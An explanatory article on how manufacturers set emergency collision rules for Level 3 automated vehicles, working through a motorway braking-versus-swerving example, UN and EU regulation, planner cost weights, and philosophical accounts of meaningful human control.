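# Meaningful human control over manufacturer-set emergency rules in automated vehicles

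## What happens when an automated vehicle meets an emergency?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers can steer, accelerate and brake for some or all of a journey. Nearly all of this driving is routine, such as holding a lane, keeping a gap and slowing for traffic. Occasionally a collision is only a second or two away, and the vehicle then acts on its *emergency rules*, which are instructions, numerical weights or trained behaviour that its manufacturer fixed in advance. The person in the driver's seat did not write these rules and has probably never seen them, but may still have a legal duty of care to people outside the car. Whether that person has enough control to meet the duty is part of a wider debate about *meaningful human control*, the kind and quality of control that humans need to remain responsible for what an automated system does.

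In law, a *duty of care* is the obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Philosophers say there is a *responsibility gap* when no human can fairly answer for a harm because none had the necessary control or knowledge. Suppose an emergency rule steers a car into a motorcyclist. There may be a responsibility gap if the person at the wheel had no time to prevent the injury and the engineers could not have foreseen it.

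### What each level of automation asks of the human

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on all roads and in all conditions). The levels matter here only because they determine what the human has to do.

Level 2 systems are *driver assistance*. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and watch the road throughout, even when allowed to let go of the wheel. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, BMW's motorway assistant works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, but the driver must still follow the traffic continuously and be ready to step in at once. Hands-free driving therefore doesn't make a system Level 3. At Level 3, the driver may also look away from the road.

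At Level 3 and above, engineers call the technology an *automated driving system*. It does all the driving within set conditions, such as on certain motorways below a certain speed. Liu Fawang, a Chinese industry ministry official quoted in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), says a Level 3 driver need not monitor the road continuously and only has to respond when the system requests it. That request is called a *transition demand*. Drivers using Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could check a phone but had to be able to retake control within ten seconds of a prompt, according to electrive's *China grants first approvals for highly automated Level 3 driving* (2025). If nobody responds, the car has to bring itself to a controlled stop, which is called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

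A driver on standby still has duties. In a Level 3 pilot in Beijing, drivers may take their eyes off the road for a while, but they may not keep them closed for long, leave the seat or undo the seat belt, according to People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human supervision within its operating area, and anyone inside is a passenger. The term *in-vehicle operator* therefore covers the person in the driver's seat who has, or may be given, some part in the driving, but not a robotaxi customer.

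### What is on public roads in late 2026

Most automation on the road is Level 2. Such systems were in 70.5 per cent of passenger cars (presumably new ones) in the first part of 2026, according to Chinese ministry figures reported in August in 聯合新聞網's *自駕安全 陸公布強制國家標準…明年7月上路*. Tesla counts 1.74 million active subscriptions to its misleadingly named Full Self-Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 as an advanced Level 2 system whose driver stays responsible, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027*. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* reports that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only to owners who add their vehicles to its robotaxi fleet.

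Level 3 has become less available in new cars. In February 2026, German buyers could get it only in the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and the company stopped offering it in mid-2026. Mercedes left its own system, Drive Pilot, out of the renewed S-Class and EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Drive Pilot had been the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers, so they can no longer get one in a new car, Jacobs notes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Cars already sold with either system presumably still have it.

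China has moved the other way, though its approved Level 3 cars are not yet on sale to consumers. Two models, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, received conditional Level 3 approval in December 2025. In Beijing the cars drive themselves in a single lane at up to 80 km/h, and in Chongqing they do so in congestion at up to 50 km/h. Ordinary consumers could not buy either model when People's Daily described the pilots in February, and in October the ministry was still working on a second batch of approvals, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). The Aito M9 and M8 are on sale with what their maker calls an "L3 architecture", as IT之家's *问界汽车面向 L3 的研发和测试体系公开，实车测试里程达 1100 万公里* (2026) reports, but the phrase refers to the cars' design and does not mean they are approved for driving with eyes off the road.

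It seems that a private buyer in Germany, the United States or China cannot order a new car with an approved Level 3 system at the end of 2026. It is unclear whether a manufacturer elsewhere, perhaps in Japan, still sells one. The gap may be short, since General Motors plans an eyes-off system for 2028 and an analyst in the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026) expects a group of companies to launch highway-speed versions at about that time. BYD, the Chinese carmaker, has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h and has also mentioned 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

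Level 4 vehicles are in everyday service in some cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached its fourteenth American city in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Toyota and Pony.ai opened a robotaxi service without safety drivers in Guangzhou in November.

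Level 3 is the rarest of the three arrangements, and the human's position in it is the hardest to describe. A supervisor has to watch and a passenger has nothing to do, but a Level 3 operator may look away while remaining, in some sense, the driver.

### A stopped car on the motorway

This discussion uses one example throughout. A Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway in a country that drives on the right. The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary car 40 m away. A motorcyclist is riding on the left, and a person is standing beside a van on the hard shoulder to the right. The figures are illustrative and don't come from an actual crash.

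In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driver assistance on an expressway in Jiangxi Province failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane. A family of three died. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and that investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. The car was Level 2, so the driver should have been watching the road, but a Level 3 system operating in the conditions it was designed for would have allowed the driver to look away.

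The arithmetic needs only school physics. A speed of 100 km/h is 27.8 metres per second, so if the car does nothing the time to impact is

40 m ÷ 27.8 m/s = 1.44 s.

Now let the car brake at once at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

27.8² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 48 m.

It has 40 m, so it hits the stopped car. The speed at impact is

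√(27.8² − 2 × 8 × 40) ≈ 11.5 m/s, or about 41 km/h,

and the collision comes (27.8 − 11.5) ÷ 8 ≈ 2.0 s after the stopped car came into view. Braking has not prevented the crash, but it has removed about five-sixths of the car's kinetic energy.

All this assumes full braking from the first instant. No real system achieves that, because sensing and computing take time and brakes need a moment to build up force. If braking starts half a second late, the impact speed is about 68 km/h, and if it starts a full second late, the impact speed is about 86 km/h.

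Speed matters just as much. At 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's system, the same car would stop in about 17 m, avoiding a collision. It would hit at about 27 km/h if it were travelling at 95 km/h, the highest speed Mercedes reached in Germany, and at about 78 km/h if it were travelling at the 120 km/h of BYD's tests. The low speed limits that made the first Level 3 cars unattractive to customers also kept them out of most emergencies of this kind. The systems manufacturers plan for 2028 will not have that protection.

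The vehicle could also physically steer around the stopped car. To clear it, the vehicle must move sideways by about its own width, say 2 m. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that takes roughly 0.9 s, during which the vehicle travels 25 m. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to turn the wheels and straighten up again, but it shows that distance alone does not rule out swerving. However, swerving would take the vehicle towards the motorcyclist on one side or the person by the van on the other. Tyres have limited grip, and using it for turning leaves less for braking, so the vehicle would reach either of them at close to its original speed.

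Braking in lane looks better here because it leads to a moderate impact between two vehicles with belts and crumple zones to protect their occupants. But if the stopped car came into view later, or the brakes responded more slowly, the impact straight ahead would be far worse, and if the left lane were empty, swerving would be the obvious choice. Somebody has to decide beforehand how the vehicle will weigh these factors.

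### From detection to manoeuvre

Engineers usually divide an automated driving system's work into five stages. The system repeats these stages many times a second, so that each pass corrects the last.

The sensors must first *detect* that something is there. BMW's Level 3 car used cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), together with detailed maps. In the example, the car ahead blocks much of the view until it changes lane, so the vehicle may get useful warning only when the obstacle is 40 m away. Stationary objects are a particular problem for radar because bridges, signs and barriers constantly return echoes, and many older assistance systems discounted echoes from things that were not moving.

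*Classification* labels each object, such as a car, motorcycle or person, usually with a degree of confidence. Mistakes at this stage affect later steps. If the software merges the person on the hard shoulder with the van, every later step will treat the two as one parked vehicle.

*Prediction* estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The stopped car will probably stay put. The motorcyclist will probably hold speed and lane, though a rider who sees the obstruction may brake or move over. The person by the van might step back or step out. None of this is certain, so the system works with likelihoods.

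The next stage is the *choice of path*, in which the software compares possible movements, such as full braking in lane, braking with a slight shift to one side, or a swerve, and selects one. An emergency rule can be a fixed order ("brake in lane unless the next lane is clear") or a set of numerical weights that make a likely collision with a person count more than damage to metal. It can also lie in the trained behaviour of a neural network, with no written instruction. Some newer systems train one network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to path, and for these systems the stages describe the task more than they describe separate pieces of software.

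The last stage is *braking or steering*. Computers direct the brakes and steering to carry out an *emergency manoeuvre*, which is braking or swerving that a system performs by itself to avoid or soften an imminent collision. Level 3 cars need backup equipment for this because the driver may not be ready to take the wheel if a part fails. Mercedes duplicated the steering, the brakes, the power supply and some of the sensors.

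Humans can act on this sequence at several points, most of them early. Months or years beforehand, engineers and managers set the emergency rules and the gap the car keeps to the vehicle in front. That gap partly determines how much warning the car gets. The in-vehicle operator decides whether to switch the system on. During the journey, a Level 2 driver may notice brake lights far ahead and slow down before an emergency develops. A Level 3 operator may do the same, but only if they choose to watch the road when the system allows them not to.

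Once the stopped car appears, a transition demand with ten seconds' notice is useless, because the automated vehicle, at 27.8 m/s, covers 278 m in that time, about seven times the distance available. International rules therefore let the system perform the emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the operator. The operator can still brake or steer, and one who happens to be looking ahead might do so in time, but experiments on takeover times give little reason to count on that. A late intervention would not necessarily help either, because someone who looks up from a phone, sees the stationary car and steers left may not have seen the motorcyclist.

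## What emergency rules do manufacturers set?

Manufacturers publish little about their emergency rules, so the clearest public evidence of their content is the law that limits them. For Level 3 cars on motorways, the main law is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems". It applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States or China. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records, and at first allowed up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

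Under this regulation, the manufacturer still writes the emergency rules. It must then show a technical service (the body that carries out approval tests) that the system meets the requirements.

### When an emergency manoeuvre begins

Regulation 157 defines an *imminent collision risk* as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision. The car must then begin an emergency manoeuvre. A car braking at 5 m/s² stops in v²/10 metres, where v is its speed in m/s, so the threshold for a stationary obstacle is about 28 m at 60 km/h, 77 m at 100 km/h and 130 m at 130 km/h. The stopped car in the motorway example appears at 40 m, well inside the threshold. Stopping in time would require braking at 9.7 m/s², which is about the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt.

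The car may brake as hard as it can, and it may also steer around the obstacle within its lane. It may leave the lane only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the risk. The swerve must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, and it must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The system should also avoid swerving out of the lane if the danger was within sensor range before it became imminent.

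These conditions forbid a swerve that would hit the motorcyclist or the person by the van, so the car in the motorway example has to brake in its lane. But the regulation doesn't specify how likely a collision must be before a swerve is forbidden, so it is unclear whether the car may move into the left lane if the software estimates a 10 per cent chance of hitting the motorcyclist. "At least as safe" is also ambiguous. It could mean that neither the occupants nor other road users may end up worse off than under braking, or that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to the other. The manufacturer has to choose a probability threshold and an interpretation, and the technical service has to accept both.

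Regulators have fixed some other numbers themselves. When a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. In effect, the formula describes a car that reacts after 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If it is closing at 10 m/s, it has to cope with any cut-in that leaves it more than about 1.2 s, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. The regulation accepts that a system may fail to avoid a collision in harder cases than this, but the system may not respond to a hard case by switching itself off.

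### How the manoeuvre relates to the operator

The system issues a transition demand, a request for the operator to take over, when it cannot keep driving under its normal conditions, for example because of an upcoming motorway exit, roadworks or a sensor failure. The operator usually has at least ten seconds to respond, and the warning must become more insistent within the first four. The car keeps driving during this time. If nobody takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which braking should not normally exceed 4 m/s². After a severe failure, this manoeuvre can begin at once.

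The car may have to perform an emergency manoeuvre before, during or without this sequence. If it avoids a collision, it continues driving and the operator may have nothing to do. If it doesn't, the system must respond to the collision as traffic law requires, for instance by stopping, and issue a transition demand.

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". The detailed provisions are weaker:

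- Steering takes priority over the system once it passes a threshold of force and duration. The manufacturer sets the threshold, which must vary with whether the operator appears attentive.
- Braking takes priority if the operator brakes harder than the system.
- Pressing the accelerator may take priority, but the manufacturer need not allow it.
- The system may weaken or suppress any of these inputs if it detects that the input itself would create an imminent collision risk.
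- If the operator tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may stay on until the danger has passed.

In the motorway example the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the operator can't override it with the brake pedal. If the operator steers left, towards the motorcyclist, the car may resist. This resistance helps if a motorcyclist is there, but is harmful if the sensors have made a false detection in an empty lane, since the operator may be the only one who can see the mistake. The manufacturer decides in advance how the car will treat both cases, because the software cannot distinguish them.

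### What the new global rules add

The UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments because countries belong to two treaties. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The other is UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement that also underlies Regulation 157.

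Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will then take effect, probably in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and to explain why if it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

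The new rules cover far more kinds of driving than lane keeping on motorways, but they are less specific about collisions. In the draft that Sidley quotes, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". The rules set no numerical performance requirements. They rely on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring once vehicles are in use and on a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group contrasted this approach with strict test methods and pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

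The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The amendment proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard. The standard is of little help in setting emergency rules, because a careful human driver with 1.4 seconds to react will probably brake or freeze, and nobody expects that driver to have a policy on how to divide risk between a motorcyclist and a pedestrian.

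The term "severity" also leaves open whose injuries count and by how much. The drafters discussed one version of this question in May 2026, when an expert from Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy group, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the proposal to a later meeting.

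### How a planner chooses a path

Engineers call the software that handles the choice of path the *planner*. Companies build planners in different ways, but a common textbook design works as follows. The planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, each with its own steering and braking, and discards the ones that the car cannot physically follow. For each remaining path, it estimates the probability of a collision with each person nearby. It also estimates how badly that collision would hurt them, based on things like impact speed, angle and whether the person has a car body around them. The cost of a path is then

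cost = Σ (weight × probability of collision × estimated harm),

where Σ means adding up over all the people involved. Real planners add further terms for comfort, progress and traffic rules, but these hardly matter when a crash is a second away. The car follows the path with the lowest cost.

The table applies this to the motorway example, using invented numbers. Harm runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), and there is one person in each car. Each cell shows the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, except in the last two columns, which show the total under two sets of weights.

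| Manoeuvre | Operator | Person in stopped car | Motorcyclist | Person by van | Cost, all weights 1 | Cost, operator's weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15 | 0 | 0 | **0.25** | 0.45 |
| Swerve left | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0 | 0.34 | **0.38** |
| Swerve right | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

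If everyone has equal weight, the car brakes in its lane. If the manufacturer gives its own customer a weight of 3, the car swerves towards the motorcyclist. The switch happens when the customer's weight passes about 2.1. The software contains no explicit instruction to hit the motorcyclist, and an engineer looking only at the weight might see just a preference for protecting the customer.

The estimates matter as much as the weights. If the weights are equal again but the software puts the chance of hitting the motorcyclist at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the calculated risk of swerving left falls to 0.17. That is lower than the risk of braking, so the car swerves. A slightly optimistic prediction of what motorcyclists do can therefore have the same effect as a weight that favors the car's occupants, and it is probably harder for an outsider to notice.

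A manufacturer can guard against both problems with a fixed prohibition, such as "never leave the lane if the chance of hitting someone is above 5 per cent". This would rule out both swerves before the vehicle adds anything up. The conditions for lane crossing in Regulation 157 look more like such a prohibition than a weight, although the manufacturer must still set the percentage.

### An explicit ethical design

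Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published an early planner with openly stated moral principles in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). The planner calculates risk as probability times harm and combines five principles.

The planner is designed to keep the total risk low. It gives priority to the person who would be worst off, so that it doesn't impose a grave risk on one person for a small benefit to many. To treat people equally, it penalises large differences in risk between them. It also takes into account who is responsible for a risk, and it limits the risk the car may impose on anyone to a maximum acceptable level.

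On the invented figures in the table, most of these principles favour braking. Braking has the lowest total risk when everyone is weighted equally, and its worst-off person carries a risk of 0.15, compared with 0.32 and 0.45 for the swerves. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.3 would rule out both swerves, even for a manufacturer that gave its customer a weight of 3. Responsibility is harder to apply. Even if a driver who carelessly ran out of fuel should bear more of the risk, the sensors can't detect carelessness, and the person in the stopped car may be a passenger who wasn't at fault.

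Geisslinger and his colleagues ran their planner in about 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a more conventional planner and one that considered only the risk to its own occupants. The ethical planner put less risk on other road users, especially unprotected ones, and somewhat more on its own occupants. This is good evidence that a planner can use such principles in ordinary traffic as well as in contrived dilemmas. It is weaker evidence about real crashes, because the simulation supplied the road users' positions and the harm model depended on the quality of its accident data. The researchers also chose how to weight the five principles, and another team could defend different weights.

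The team released its code, and researchers in Munich have since developed the idea further. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (Geisslinger and others, 2023) focuses on the limit itself, including how much risk a car may take before it should slow down or stop. No manufacturer appears to have announced that its production cars use the Munich planner or anything similarly explicit, so the planner shows only what a manufacturer could disclose.

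### When there is no written rule

When a trained neural network produces the car's path, an engineer cannot tell from inspecting the network how much weight it gives a motorcyclist's safety. Its behaviour in an emergency depends on millions or billions of numbers together, none of which stands for a particular person or principle.

The manufacturer makes its choices when it trains and tests the model. An early example is *ChauffeurNet* (2018) by Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo. They trained a network to imitate human drivers and found that 30 million examples of good driving were not enough. Good drivers rarely crash, so the examples included hardly any situations where something was going wrong. The researchers therefore altered the recorded drives to create near-misses and collisions, and penalized the network for colliding or leaving the road.

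Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues reached a similar result in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and learns from a score for the outcome. Imitation alone did well in easy traffic, but adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38 per cent in the most difficult scenarios.

When a company trains a model to handle emergencies, someone there decides which crashes to simulate, how often each kind appears and how large the penalties are. If hitting a cyclist and hitting a parked car carry the same penalty, training does little to steer the model towards the parked car instead of the cyclist. If the training set has thousands of cars stopped on motorways but few people standing beside vans, the model will probably handle the people less well. These decisions set the model's priorities, as the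 weights in the table do, but less predictably, because changing the penalties affects behaviour only through further training.

A manufacturer can find out what rule it has made by testing the model. It can run the motorway example in simulation ten thousand times, with small changes in speed and position, and count how often the car brakes, swerves left or swerves right. It can then reject the model if the results cross a set threshold, and that threshold is a written rule even if the model contains none.

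Manufacturers can also add conventional software that checks each path a learned model proposes and can brake hard instead. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology, published formulas for this purpose in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formulas define a safe distance from speeds, reaction time and assumed braking, and they require a set response once the car is too close. Someone has to choose how hard to assume the car in front can brake, and assuming harder braking means longer gaps and slower traffic.

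### Legal limits on the weights

Germany was the first country to set out detailed ethical rules for automated vehicles. An ethics commission appointed by the transport minister and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules in 2017. Under these rules, human life takes priority over animals and property, so a car should accept damage to a van if that prevents an injury. In an unavoidable accident, the car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also may not trade victims off against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of driving must not sacrifice those who do not.

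The ban on offsetting victims against one another reflects German constitutional law, in which every human life has equal value and the state may not treat a person as a mere means. Partly for this reason, the Federal Constitutional Court in 2006 struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Legal scholars have worried that crash algorithms might violate the same principle. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) notes in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that letting algorithms decide about life and death could seem to endorse the idea that some lives are worth less than others.

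The commission also said that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the situation and cannot be standardised or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. This is plausible as a moral claim, but the manufacturer still has a practical problem, because the car will do something when both paths endanger a life. If engineers write no special rule, the car will follow its ordinary planner, which they also chose.

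German lawmakers put some of these ideas into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The section requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to aim to prevent and reduce harm. If the system must choose between harms, it must consider the importance of what would be harmed and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.

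The EU adopted similar wording a year later in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but added that the system may not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside it. This would presumably forbid the weight of 3 in the table. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex keeps the annex containing these requirements as the standard for approval.

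However, neither law covers the car in the motorway example. Section 1e applies to vehicles with an "autonomous driving function", which need no person to drive them. The government explained in its Bundestag bill that these vehicles required new legislation because existing European approval law always assumed that somebody was driving. The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles and leaves Level 3 to Regulation 157. That regulation's provisions on emergency manoeuvres do not ban weighting people by their characteristics or favouring occupants, though constitutional or product liability law may forbid some of these weights. Still, the most explicit limits apply to vehicles with no driver, leaving less guidance for cars in which a human still has duties.

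Even where the limits apply, they are hard to follow, because the EU regulation also requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. A motorcyclist has no crumple zone, so a planner can reasonably assign more harm to hitting one, and riding a motorcycle is not a personal characteristic in the usual sense. But an 80-year-old pedestrian is much more likely to die from a given impact than a 20-year-old. An accurate harm model would include age, and the cost formula would then steer the car towards the younger person. The safest interpretation is to estimate harm from the type of road user and the physics of the impact, and to leave out age even though this makes the estimate less accurate.

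### Are these choices real?

Much of the public debate has used versions of the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The researcher Heather Roff argues in *The Folly of Trolleys* (2018) that this is the wrong model for automated vehicles. The person in the thought experiment makes a single choice and knows what each option will cause, whereas a vehicle makes a long series of small decisions with incomplete information about where things are and what will happen next. Its software selects behaviour that scores well on average against an objective, without a separate step for choosing a victim.

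Other critics add that such situations are rare, and that a car able to recognise a dilemma could usually have slowed down before reaching it. Engineers also have reason to fear that a rule to swerve would cause more accidents through false alarms than it prevented. Braking in lane is predictable for other road users, and the car can release the brakes if the sensors were wrong.

Roff is right about the engineering, and the five-stage process in the motorway example is much closer to her description than to the tram case. But manufacturers may still make decisions about who gets hurt. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argues in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that ordinary driving distributes risk all the time. When a car passes a cyclist, moving a little further away protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. A planner has to choose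 a position in the lane, and will use the same one on thousands of roads.

In *The Trolley, The Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care...* (2019), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan describe a statistical version of the trolley problem, in which a design choice affects who dies across many crashes. They compare it to fitting bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some large cars, which protect the vehicle but make collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. No driver with a bull bar chooses to kill a particular pedestrian, but regulators can count the deaths. Similarly, two planners might each lead to ten deaths over the same enormous distance, with eight occupants and two cyclists killed under one and five of each under the other. A manufacturer that picks one of them has made a decision about cyclists' lives, even if none of the ten crashes involved a dilemma.

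Roff would probably accept much of this, since her own objection draws attention to the values in the software's objective. The remaining dispute is whether trolley cases help people think about those values. They seem useful for exposing a hidden weight, as the table does, but misleading about where most of the harm comes from. In the motorway example, if the stopped car had come into view at 50 m instead of 40 m, the automated car could have stopped in time by braking fully from the first instant, without having to choose between people. The gap that a manufacturer sets between vehicles in ordinary driving may therefore matter more than any rule it sets for the last second before a crash.

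## What makes human control meaningful?

Whether any human controls a car that is following an emergency rule depends on what counts as control. The best-developed accounts of control began in a debate about weapons.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. British ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step that could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if that counted as human control, the ministers' promise would not rule out any weapon.

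The group therefore asked for control over each attack. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that others were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way when applied to cars, because an engineer may control the emergency rule even though nobody controls the particular collision.

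An older demand was that a human stay "in the loop", meaning that a person takes some part in the process before the machine acts. Critics thought this too weak. Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made the same point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, likewise wanted trained operators to make informed and conscious decisions.

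If the car in the motorway example displayed "Swerve left?" and waited for the operator to press a button, the operator would be in the loop. But an operator looking up from a phone would not know about the motorcyclist, would have about a second to find out, and could only accept or refuse that one manoeuvre.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out why a person in the loop may still lack meaningful control. They may lack information or options, or may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process. A car's operator, for example, can press the brake but cannot change how the planner weighs a motorcyclist's safety. Even a person with real influence may not understand what the system can do, or may not be in a mental state to respond.

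The two philosophers drew on the debate about free will, which concerns the kind of control that makes people responsible for ordinary actions. They built on *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes fully explain it. Compatibilists don't base responsibility on a special power to escape causes, so in their view people can remain responsible after handing a decision to a machine.

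Their starting point is *guidance control*, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defined in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions:

- The process is moderately responsive to reasons. When there are strong reasons to act, or not to act, it can recognise them and lead to the right action in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
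- The process is the person's own. They have taken responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. Their decision process does not respond to a reason they accept, so they lack guidance control. The second condition excludes people who act under brainwashing or similar manipulation, but not people who knowingly hand a decision over. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the result.

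Guidance control doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner steers right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have turned the car right if she had tried to go left, but she still guided it and is responsible for the turn. By the same reasoning, a human might control what an automated vehicle does even if nobody can change it at the last moment.

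### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which humans act, and apply both conditions to the humans and the machine together. They restate the first with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

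The last two are *subjunctive conditionals*, claims about what would happen if things were different. Suppose a viewer leaves the room during a tennis final, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off. In fact rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing last year's final, which Federer won against the same opponent. He then wins this year's too. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year's final is true and reasonable, but they would have held it even if he had lost, so they did not know he had won.

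The same test applies to a car's sensors and software. The system tracks whether there is a motorcyclist in the left lane if it would register one who was there and would not register one who wasn't. A single correct answer does not show this. A network might have learned to recognise motorcyclists by their headlights because nearly every rider in its training data had one switched on. It would then detect a rider whose headlight was on but miss one whose bulb had failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They accept that no system is perfectly reliable, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

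*Tracking* requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to human moral reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. To be under meaningful human control, the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery lie between a human and the system's effects.

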